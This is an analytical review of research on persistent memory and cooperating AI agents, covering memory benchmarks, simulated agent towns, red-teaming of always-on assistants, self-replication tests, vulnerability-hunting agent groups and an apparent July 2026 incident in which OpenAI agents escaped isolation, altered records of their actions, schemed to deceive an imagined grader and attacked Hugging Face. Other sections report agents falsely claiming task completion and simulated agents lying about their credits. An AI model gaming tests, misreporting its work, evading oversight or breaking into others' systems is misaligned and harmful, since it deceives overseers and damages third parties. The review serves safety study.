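Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 1,000 data science problems that originally came from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum. Three models attempted the problems with and without Spark's recommendations, and a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded their code from 1 to 5. The smallest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, has 30 billion weights and can run on ordinary hardware. With Spark, its average score rose from 4.23 to 4.89, and the number of its solutions graded 5 rose from 707 to 953. The average for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 4.50 to 4.91, and the average for GPT-5-Codex, the strongest of the three, rose from 4.78 to 4.83.

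So the small model with Spark scored higher than the large one without it. But the result is weaker evidence for shared experience than it looks, because no group of agents had built up the store through its own work. Instead, an older model, GPT-4o, attempted each problem, saw the correct reference solution, and then wrote the kind of hints a developer might give an assistant. Tablan and colleagues don't describe setting any problems aside, so the store apparently held hints based on the answers to the test questions.

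Spark's store also contained about 34,000 pieces of software documentation, which the models working without Spark could not search. The experiment added documentation and experience together, so we can't tell from the averages how much each contributed. Tablan and colleagues examined six problems individually, which gives some idea of the separate effects. In three, documentation alone raised the small model from a low grade to a 5. The other three needed the hints as well, and in two of these, documentation alone lowered the grade.

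The grading is another weakness. The problems come with tests that run the code and check the result, but the headline figures are based on grades from another model, Gemini. It gave the human-written reference solutions an average of only 4.28. Tablan and colleagues show that some of those solutions are clumsy, but a grader that marks down accepted answers may be rewarding style as well as correctness.

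### Memory with a checkable result

The later experiment is a better test of persistence. It uses a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated bank customers and has to work out the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. A program checks whether the agent left the customer database in the right state. The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times. In the comparison condition, it could search the same documents but remembered nothing between attempts, so the difference between conditions comes from memory alone.

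Tablan and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback. With the weaker kind, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded and had to draw its own lesson. With the stronger kind, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. In another experiment, each model read the finished memory store the other had built from corrections, without adding to it.

| Model | Memory | Success rate per attempt |
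|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | Own lessons from success or failure | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large | Own lessons from corrections | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large | Store built by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own lessons from corrections | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Store built by Mistral Large | 31.4% |

Mistral Large did better with the memory store Sonnet 5 had built than Sonnet 5 did with no memory. Replacing a model therefore doesn't erase what it learned, and a weaker model can gain some of a stronger one's skill. This matters for safety because a developer might withdraw a dangerous model but leave its notes in place. The weaker model's notes also helped the stronger one, because the two had solved different tasks.

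The agents improved almost entirely on tasks they had met before. By the time they first attempted the last tasks, the memory store already held lessons from most of the others. On first attempts, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks when it was learning from corrections and 6 when it had no memory, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the fourth attempt it was solving 23. The tasks depend on separate rules, so lessons from one were little help with another. Lessons may transfer better between programming tasks. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) compared several kinds of memory across six coding benchmarks and got the best average results from insights, ahead of summaries, workflows and full records of earlier work.

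Much of the improvement also came from outside the agent. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 tasks on all four attempts. With memory, it solved 22 of these at least once when someone gave it the answer after each failure, but only 5 when it was told just whether it had succeeded. A second run without memory would probably have solved a few of the 84 by luck, so 5 is not clearly more than chance. The overall rise from 6.4% to 10.3% is better evidence that the agent's own notes help, though Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once and work for the company that sells Spark.

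### Five simulated towns

Memory can also change how agents treat one another. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns in which ten agents lived for 15 days. Each town had more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. Agents died if they ran out of energy. They could propose new rules, share out resources, create agents or remove them, and a proposal passed with 70% of the vote. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents could break them.

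Every agent had three kinds of memory. The software automatically kept a dated log of what the agent saw, did and said, and the agent could search this log. The agent also wrote a diary summarising recent events. A separate record listed its relations with each other agent, such as alliances, conflicts and levels of trust. An agent could therefore act on a past conflict or keep a promise long after the conversation had left its context window.

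All five towns started with the same roles, rules and resources. Four used one model each, and the fifth mixed the four models.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Course of events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No recorded crimes, 58 proposals and 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Some government, but crimes kept rising, and agents shared elaborate stories with no basis in the town's records |
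| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime and no votes, with the agents failing to coordinate and dying out |
| Mixed | 3 | Many votes but little agreement, and crimes that rose quickly and then levelled off |

Claude's town had problems that don't appear in its crime figures. Its agents voted in favour 98% of the time, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. The town also had the most proven deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down without help, when the town's ledger showed that it had credits left.

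Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, but they report figures from only one representative run of each. Each town counts as one observation rather than ten because its agents affect one another, and a single arson attack can start a feud that involves all of them. Even three runs with the same outcome would be compatible, by the usual 5% standard, with up to 63% of runs ending differently. The experiment shows that identical starting conditions can lead to very different societies. It can't support a ranking of the models, and Akkil and colleagues don't claim to offer one. They used some of the vendors' cheaper models to save money.

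The same caution applies to their argument that agents adapt to the agents around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the town with only Grok agents, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Calmer neighbours could explain the difference, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and copies of the same model could behave very differently there. One Gemini agent in that town broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, and another in 0.6%.

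The experiment also can't isolate the effect of memory, because the agents in every town had it. It does provide examples of what lasted, such as a research partnership between the mixed town's two Claude agents that nobody had assigned. This is a better example than the agents' official roles, which the software repeated in each agent's instructions. The two agents wrote papers that cited earlier ones, and on day 12 one of them published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions with four predictions to check later.

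The survivors in the mixed town also relied on a false record for several days. They had voted to create a new agent called Lux, and the town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared in the list of residents. The survivors continued to prepare for Lux's arrival, passing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter to the newcomer. Checking the list of residents would have exposed the mistake.

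### Assistants that never switch off

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents lasting memory and had them interact with people, who were absent from the simulated towns. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messaging services, files and scheduled jobs. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock and had its own virtual machine and email account. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

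The agents' memory consisted of text files. One held long-term notes, others held daily logs, and others described the agent's personality, its owner and its operating instructions. The software put the main files into the context window on every turn, and the agent could edit any of them, including its instructions. If an outsider persuaded an agent to change one of these files, the change could affect every later conversation.

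The agents ran for two weeks, but they mostly stayed in the role of assistant and did little independent work. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to see whether anything needs doing, which an agent could use to pursue a plan over days, but the agents rarely did this. Even one whose owner had told it to act autonomously kept asking for detailed instructions. Scheduled jobs also often failed until a software update on 10 February, and people had to restart them.

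Some errors recurred because an agent kept running without a reliable record of what it had done. One agent, told to check its email and reply where appropriate, kept answering the same messages because it had no record of which ones it had dealt with. Its owner first asked it to devise a way of keeping track, and eventually limited it to unread mail.

Other errors did lasting damage. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret, then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for this. After more pressure and two confirmations, it reset its email set-up and lost access to its mail. Shapira and colleagues also found that agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the computer's files showed otherwise, and that unsafe practices sometimes spread from one agent to another. If an agent saves a false report of success to its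 memory, it has no reason to try the task again.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and a single example is enough to show that one exists, so their results don't show how often these failures happen. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people access to an agent. The experiment didn't include agents without memory for comparison, so its evidence on persistence consists of individual cases.

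### Copying a model to another machine

Notes and background processes last only as long as someone keeps running the model. If an agent copied its own weights to a computer it controlled, it would no longer depend on its developer, and the copy would keep running even if the developer shut down the original.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives results from tests of the skills needed for such self-replication. The institute tracked 11 of the 20 tests in its RepliBench set over time. They cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying a model onto the new machines and staying there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

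The tasks are simplified, and the institute judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. The models were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep access. If four stages had an average success rate of 60% and their outcomes were independent, an agent with one try at each would complete all four at most 13% of the time.

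Persistence would change that figure. If every stage had a 60% chance of success, an agent that kept its progress and could try each stage up to three times would finish about 77% of the time. This calculation ignores the risk that failed attempts could expose the agent. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate without being instructed to. The tested models are now more than a year old, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so 60% is best treated as a historical figure.

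### Testing a system that changes with use

Developers mostly test a model before release and assume the results describe what users will get. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for systems that learn after release. A system can learn within one conversation, through a memory store that lasts between conversations, or through changes to its weights.

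Their argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be a request and *z* the system's state, including its stored notes and its weights. The system draws its answer from a probability distribution *p*(answer | *z*, *x*). A release test covers many values of *x* but only one value of *z*, the state on the day of release. A user who has worked with the system for fifty sessions gets answers from a different *z*. Adding questions to the release test doesn't fix this, because they go to the same unused system.

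In the banking experiment, Mistral Large had a success rate of 6.4% with an empty memory and 28.9% with another model's notes, although its weights were the same. Common test software makes this effect of memory easy to miss. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that five built for benchmarks treated every task as independent, while five meant for everyday programming kept information between tasks.

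A system can become more capable, but its behaviour can also worsen. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that helps a security researcher with legitimate work and, as a side effect, becomes skilled at exploiting weaknesses. An attacker could also deliberately ask a series of chemistry questions that each look harmless but gradually make the system less likely to refuse dangerous ones.

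One proposed evaluation would test the path a system takes over many sessions. Evaluators would run copies of the system in a sandbox and give each a different history. Some histories would be scripted, some would come from simulated users who react to the system's answers, and others would come from the system choosing what to do next. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, run ordinary tests of ability and safety, then let the system continue. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can reach and how often ordinary use leads to them.

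The same data would also train a monitor for use after release. The monitor would forecast a system's later behaviour from its current state and the requests it is about to receive. If it predicted dangerous behaviour, or if its forecasts became unreliable, the developer could pause the system's learning or return it to an earlier state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own and recognise that the plan might not work. Small differences in history could grow until forecasts are useless, as happens with long-range weather forecasts. A system might also have harmful patterns of behaviour that only rare histories lead to, and no number of harmless test runs can prove that there are none. The number of possible histories is enormous, since just ten different sessions can come in more than 3.6 million orders. Pacchiardi and colleagues disagree with the view that filters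 on a system's inputs and outputs are enough, because a system may acquire abilities that the filters were never designed to catch.

Evaluators can copy a shared memory store and test a model with it, which covers every agent that reads from the store, whereas private memories would need a test for each user. But a bad entry in a shared store also reaches every agent at once, and the store's contents depend on what the whole group has done. What earlier agents left behind matters in both the handover of work between OpenAI's agents and the reuse of accounts between runs of a UK government test.

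### Stored mistakes

Memory that also preserves errors might hold a group back as much as it helps. The survivors who prepared for Lux are one example, and there are reasons to expect others. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that stored content affects what a system retrieves next and can reinforce itself. An agent that reads a wrong note may act on it and record the outcome in the same terms, adding a second note that repeats the error.

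Even correct notes can do harm. In the banking tests, a rule that suited one customer could be wrong for another whose situation looked similar. The measured harm was small. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large solved at least once without memory, it still solved 11 with lessons from verdicts and 10 with lessons from corrections, and Tablan and colleagues judged that these losses could be due to chance. Correct notes did not guarantee success either. When the agent had corrections in its store and solved a task on one attempt, it failed the next attempt 35% of the time.

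Tablan and colleagues cite other research that found larger problems. Zahn and Chana found that when software repeatedly condensed an agent's context to save space, the agent lost 60% of its facts, and limits on its behaviour disappeared without notice. Such an agent could remember its goal but forget what it was not allowed to do. In another experiment, giving one model's memories directly to a different model sometimes made it perform worse than it did with no memories.

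On balance, the controlled comparisons favour memory, but they tested it under ideal conditions. The banking agents were always told correctly whether they had succeeded, and they could write to memory only after a task ended, which kept them from recording confident mistakes partway through. Outside such tests, feedback is often late, missing or wrong. Memory should therefore help most in work where results can be checked quickly, such as hacking.

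Protecting notes from change can make false ones harder to remove. The banking agents had instructions never to contradict or weaken an entry marked as a verified rule. An agent whose experience conflicted with such a rule could only save a separate note about the conflict. This was sensible when every correction was right, but if feedback were unreliable, a false rule would get the same protection.

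## Forty-five agents searching for software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is an error in a program that an attacker could exploit, for example to crash the program or take control of the computer it runs on. Searching for vulnerabilities suits AI agents because they can often test a suspected one immediately by running the program on a specially made input. Attackers and defenders both want to find vulnerabilities first, so a faster search method is useful to either side.

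The work is also easy to split among agents that never communicate. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. The model ranks each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then take different files, starting with the most promising, and a final agent checks whether each reported bug is real and matters. Giving each agent its own file makes them less likely to all find the same bug. About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old vulnerability and several dozen other bugs.

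### A forum, peer review and an arbiter

To find out whether cooperation would improve on this, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. Anthropic asked the agents to review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each submitted vulnerability was valid and new. Anthropic ran the experiment with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.8.

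Nobody gave the agents roles or told them which parts of the code to search. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of vulnerability. Specialising makes sense here because an agent that has learned to recognise one kind of error can look for it in all 15 projects. But Anthropic doesn't report how many agents specialised, what the tools did or whether other agents used them, so it's unclear how much specialisation added to the results.

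Other companies assign the roles themselves. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, designed a procedure with one "hunter" agent for each class of attack and other agents that try to disprove the hunters' findings. Microsoft's MDASH system runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. It found all 21 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had planted in a test program, with no false alarms. The test measured the whole system, so it doesn't show how much specialisation contributed.

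Anthropic's agents didn't depend on one another's findings, so if one missed a bug, the others could carry on as before. The task therefore lacks the chain of discoveries that makes sharing so valuable in the three-step example. The forum could still help the agents avoid duplicating work and spread useful techniques, and peer review could filter out false reports.

### The yield per token

Anthropic compared the group with independent agents that each searched a different part of the code. These are the figures for Mythos Preview:

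| | Communicating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

The group found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens. It found them at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, or three times as many as the independent agents. This looks like a coordination gain (the group's result divided by that of independent agents on the same total budget) of about 3.

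The group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21, including 12 that the group also found. The independent agents therefore added only nine, for a total of 275. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, although more than half of the independent agents' finds overlapped with the group's. If the group had used another 6.5 million tokens at its usual rate of discovery, it would have found about 64 more vulnerabilities. Running both methods is therefore worthwhile only if the nine extra finds are unusually important or the group's rate was about to fall.

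The Opus 4.8 group used the same forum and review process and found 41 vulnerabilities, less than a sixth of the Mythos Preview total, though the comparison isn't adjusted for the number of tokens each group used. Cooperation evidently didn't make up for a weaker model, as one would expect of an enabling capability.

All these totals rely on an AI arbiter, but human checks of other Mythos Preview findings give some idea of how reliable they are. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, human experts assessed 1,752 vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. If the 90.6% rate applied to the group's finds, about 241 of the 266 would be real. The severity of the 266 is also unknown, which matters because an attacker may gain more from one serious flaw than from fifty minor ones.

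The comparison may favour the group in two smaller ways. Anthropic doesn't say whether the independent agents' reports went through the same arbiter, and a stricter check on those reports would lower their total. Its graph also counts "tokens sampled", which normally means the tokens a model writes. If so, the figures leave out the forum posts the group's agents read, although reading them also uses computing power.

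### Freedom to choose where to search

Anthropic told the independent agents to look in the core directories, the folders that hold each project's central code. The group could look anywhere, and about half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside those directories. When Anthropic counted only vulnerabilities in the core directories, the two methods seemed to use a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

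Based on the rounded figures, the group would have found roughly 64 vulnerabilities on 6.5 million tokens. Half of that is 32, compared with 21 for the independent agents. That lowers the ratio from 3 to about 1.5, and with counts this small, the remaining difference isn't clearly more than chance.

However, this correction may go too far, because it counts all the group's tokens but only half its finds. If half the tokens were also used on code outside the core directories, the group found about 133 core vulnerabilities with 13.5 million tokens. That is again 9.9 per million, three times the independent rate. Anthropic doesn't report how the tokens were divided.

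Even a threefold advantage in the core directories wouldn't isolate the effect of communication. The group's agents could move to whichever core files looked easiest, while each independent agent had to search the section it was given. Anthropic changed two things at once and ran only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Free to search anywhere | Assigned a section |
|---|---|---|
| **Communicating** | 266 finds on 27 million tokens | Not run |
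| **Independent** | Not run | 21 finds on 6.5 million tokens |

The most useful condition to add would be 45 independent agents with the same freedom and prompt and 27 million tokens, but no forum. Researchers would count each distinct vulnerability once, however many agents reported it. The coordination gain would be about 3 if these agents found 90 vulnerabilities, but only 1.06 if they found 250, in which case freedom would explain nearly all of the group's advantage.

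Forty-five agents searching for vulnerabilities would probably waste a good deal of effort finding the same ones. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had models search for 95 known vulnerabilities, and a single pass found, on average, 68% as many as four identical passes. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-handling library, each reported between 125 and 147 possible bugs. The second scan added about 32 new ones, the third added 18, and later scans added fewer still.

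Different models also tend to find the same bugs, which limits how much using several could reduce the overlap. *PROBE* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug in the reference set if all nine runs had found it, and a 5% chance if none had.

These results come from repeated searches of the same code. Agents choosing among 15 whole projects would have more room to spread out, at least at first. But 18 of the 30 agents in Anthropic's game experiment chose the same branch name, so copies of a model can make the same choice even when they have many options.

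If a forum helps mainly by preventing duplicates, a list of assignments could do the same with fewer resources. Anthropic could test this by dividing all the code, including the parts outside the core directories, among independent agents. If they matched the group's 266 on the same budget, the forum would have done little more than divide up the files. The group would have an advantage only if it did better than both these agents and independent agents without assigned code.

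### Is a group only more computing power?

A sceptic can read the experiment as evidence that a group is just a way to use more computing power. The 45 agents had four times as many tokens as the independent agents, and much of the remaining difference in results may come from where they searched. If so, safety testers don't need special tests for groups and could instead test independent agents with more tokens.

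Experiments in other domains count against this as a general claim. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions. All the agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and had the same allowance of moves. Teams of five communicating agents completed 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens, as the sceptic would expect, but matching their completion rate took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used.

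Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual allowance on two of the games, and it still did worse than the team. But when five agents shared one agent's allowance, the team did worse than a lone agent. Communication helped only when each agent could explore enough to find something worth sharing. The games also have successive levels, so what one agent learns can help the others get further. Agents looking for separate bugs gain less from each other's findings, and Park and colleagues say that Anthropic's experiment leaves unclear how much communication improved efficiency.

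William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, accepts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that groups and individual agents find similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token, although Anthropic says this only of the core directories. But he argues that searching for bugs doesn't test what makes groups useful in a real attack. Agents working in parallel can take more actions before the defenders respond. An attacker may also need to link several findings, and Anderson says current models rarely connect findings from different fields unless prompted, even when they have the necessary knowledge. If one agent asked another to check its code for a specific weakness, the group might become much better at combining flaws into a working attack.

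Anderson offers no measurements for either argument. The one about speed supports using many agents, since 45 agents, even working independently, can do in a day what would take one agent a month and a half at the same pace. Communication makes them faster only when one agent's discovery saves the others work, for example when a stolen password lets all of them into a system.

The argument about linking is more relevant, but the evidence is mixed. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents exploited real vulnerabilities that single agents could not. Newer models, however, can do more of the linking alone. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into one attack on a web browser. Cloudflare tested the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories and, according to The Decoder, found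 that it could turn several small flaws into a working attack where earlier models left the chain unfinished.

Cloudflare nevertheless considers a single agent insufficient and uses up to 50 in parallel, with some trying to refute the others' findings. A group may also have an advantage when the flaws lie in different systems and no single agent has read about all of them. Bug counts can't settle this because they don't measure whether agents combine flaws. A better test would require agents to link flaws found in separate places and compare communicating agents with independent ones on the same budget. The attack on Hugging Face provides some real-world evidence, since agents there used exploits that others had shared.

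### Anthropic's prediction

Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination of this kind will come to "dominate over uncoordinated brute-force search". The group kept finding vulnerabilities at a steady pace, which gives the prediction some support, because repeated independent scans of the same code soon yield fewer. However, the group had far more code to search, so it might have kept up that pace without any communication.

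A steady pace also doesn't make clear whether specialising helped the agents. Their rate might rise as they get better at finding particular types of bug, but it could stay level because they used up the easy bugs as they improved, or because specialising made little difference. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by giving experienced agents and fresh copies the same unsearched project and comparing how many vulnerabilities each group finds.

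## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, unlike Anthropic, which gave its 45 agents a forum and asked them to review one another's work. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found one another anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

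Two reports of 26 August 2026 give the fullest accounts. OpenAI wrote one, and two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the other after six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. To check that few transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and traced all but one to a likely author in the collection. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where marked. Their account ends on 13 July.

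### From a test to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, many for several days.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR refers to the research model by OpenAI's term "highly persistent internal model", or HPIM, while OpenAI's report calls it the internal-only research model. According to MindStudio's *How OpenAI's Internal Model Hacked Hugging Face's Servers*, press coverage also calls it IM1, short for "internal model one".

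The agents got past their isolation and altered some records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale changes.

Many agents had a task they could not solve in the intended way. Late on 8 July, one of them, later known as PHASEONE10841, left a request for help in a store of software packages all the agents could reach. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking the programs, which, as METR understands it, would have been enough for full marks. But the agents had read the paper that introduced the test, and they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without hacking the programs. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but the agents spent the next few days trying to deceive one.

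The agents turned to Hugging Face for clues about this imagined grader because the site hosts datasets that include records of other models attempting similar tests. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, another agent began running its own commands on them. OpenAI reports that its agents eventually downloaded four private code repositories and ran code on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

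### Requests, mailboxes, holds and signatures

METR used patterns in the text to sort the messages from 7 to 13 July:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The sorting left out about 75,000 entries, but most of these look like pieces of files. Each entry could hold only a short text, so agents had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of entries.

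Requests were most common on the first evening. In a typical request, an agent named the recipient, described a problem and said where to reply. Agents with the same task also sought each other out and formed teams. Later, most messages passed on information or ideas, usually about ways to cheat.

As the list of messages grew, agents had trouble finding their replies. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, and told others to post there. By the following morning the practice was spreading through imitation, and METR found an agent that looked at another agent's mailbox and decided to make one like it. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted 19,504 messages in mailboxes.

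The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They could place a hold to ask others to leave something alone, or use a veto to block a proposed action. Some resources had an owner, the only agent supposed to change them. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner, agent B, was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in an earlier emergency and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and B later thanked it.

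The same rules were sometimes only a formality. One agent with a riskier proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten shared code despite its hold, and it rushed to reverse the change before the code ran.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to add digital signatures to their messages. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. At least 19 agents published keys that day, and they signed 429 messages. The signatures could confirm that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had given its true name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

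### A handover and a division of labour

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where the brackets replace a detail that OpenAI removed. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. PHASEONE[big] learned from the file that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected some source code, so it skipped that job.

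PHASEONE[big] went on to organise projects involving hundreds of agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though this figure is rough because it compares counts from two different methods. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. Recipients often passed on parts of their work, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Most assignments came from other agents, so the group had several overlapping teams rather than one chain of command.

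Coordinators put some agents in charge of whole projects. One of these agents had to work out when the group's computing environments would restart, because the group hoped a restart would load easier versions of their tasks. The agent made little progress. After a wave of restarts surprised the whole group, other agents built automatic monitors that reported to the board.

Recruiters persuaded other agents to volunteer for experiments that were likely to end the volunteer's run, or at least ruin its chance of completing its own task. PHASEONE[big] often told a long-running agent to do this recruiting and to look for agents with little budget left. In one kind of experiment, the volunteer submitted its answer and left behind a program to report on the grading after the volunteer had stopped running.

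The group needed about two days to make this work well. Some early volunteers got brief signals back on 9 July, but several attempts failed the next day. On 11 July, at least a dozen agents sent suggestions and code to a volunteer called URI23816B, whose program then reported the beginning of the command that started the grader.

Volunteering for experiments could be risky. Agent 53927 agreed to try to force a restart and never reported back, and other agents soon warned against repeating the experiment. When agent KAM1196A tried to delay an experiment by two hours, a recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds and urged it to keep its promise. KAM1196A seems to have given in, although the investigators didn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

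Many of the agents that took risks for the group had little to lose, because they had already seen a calculated flag and believed that the grader would fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" before it agreed to end its run. The agent that first proposed the grading experiment was more cautious. It put the risk to its own task at more than 10% and deleted its program minutes before submitting its answer.

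METR saw no sign of agents accepting help without giving any, and explicit trades were rare. Agents mostly posted their findings and joined whichever projects seemed to need help.

OpenAI assigned none of these roles. Since nearly all the agents ran on one model, they differed mainly in their tasks, their budgets and what they had read. Budget seems to have mattered most, because coordinators and recruiters needed time, whereas volunteers often had little left. Agents also specialised somewhat by type of work, settling into separate "lanes" during the attack.

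### What remained when agents stopped

Agents at OpenAI had used improvised message boards since 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the software store asking for a missing file. By early July, agents were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages again, in a different form.

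No message about the old board survived for these agents to read. However, OpenAI points out that the research model had trained while agents were using that board. The idea of a board may have survived in the model's weights, where deleting files couldn't remove it. The agents may also have come up with the idea again. In its transcript, PHASEONE10841 works out that other agents were present and could read what it wrote. It didn't know that others had started a smaller board about six hours earlier.

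The evidence that agents built on earlier work is clearer after 13 July. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing scheme. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used it to regain administrator rights there. This model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's later flagship Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the banking experiment, one model improved by reading another's lessons. Here, a model gained access it might not have obtained by itself, without anyone arranging the transfer.

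Many agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know why. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity on the board fell sharply.

The loss of the coordinators may have made little difference, although the timing suggests that the group depended on them. Many ordinary agents stopped too, and the attack had not found the clues they wanted. The attack continued on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code almost a day later, early on 13 July, with the help of a key that agents had taken on 11 July. New coordinators had emerged by then. Hugging Face shut the agents out later that day.

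### How the attack spread through the group

The group had no top-level agent. Each agent started with its own ExploitGym task and took up the attack after reading the board. Fortune (2026) quoted someone asking whether there had been "value drift" between a top-level agent and its subagents, but that was in July, before the reports appeared.

About 20% of the agents were working on Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, when one of them confirmed that they could extract data from it. Later that day, over 90% were. METR bases these figures on 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand, and notes that some may have taken part only briefly.

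The investigators had AI software identify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
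| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

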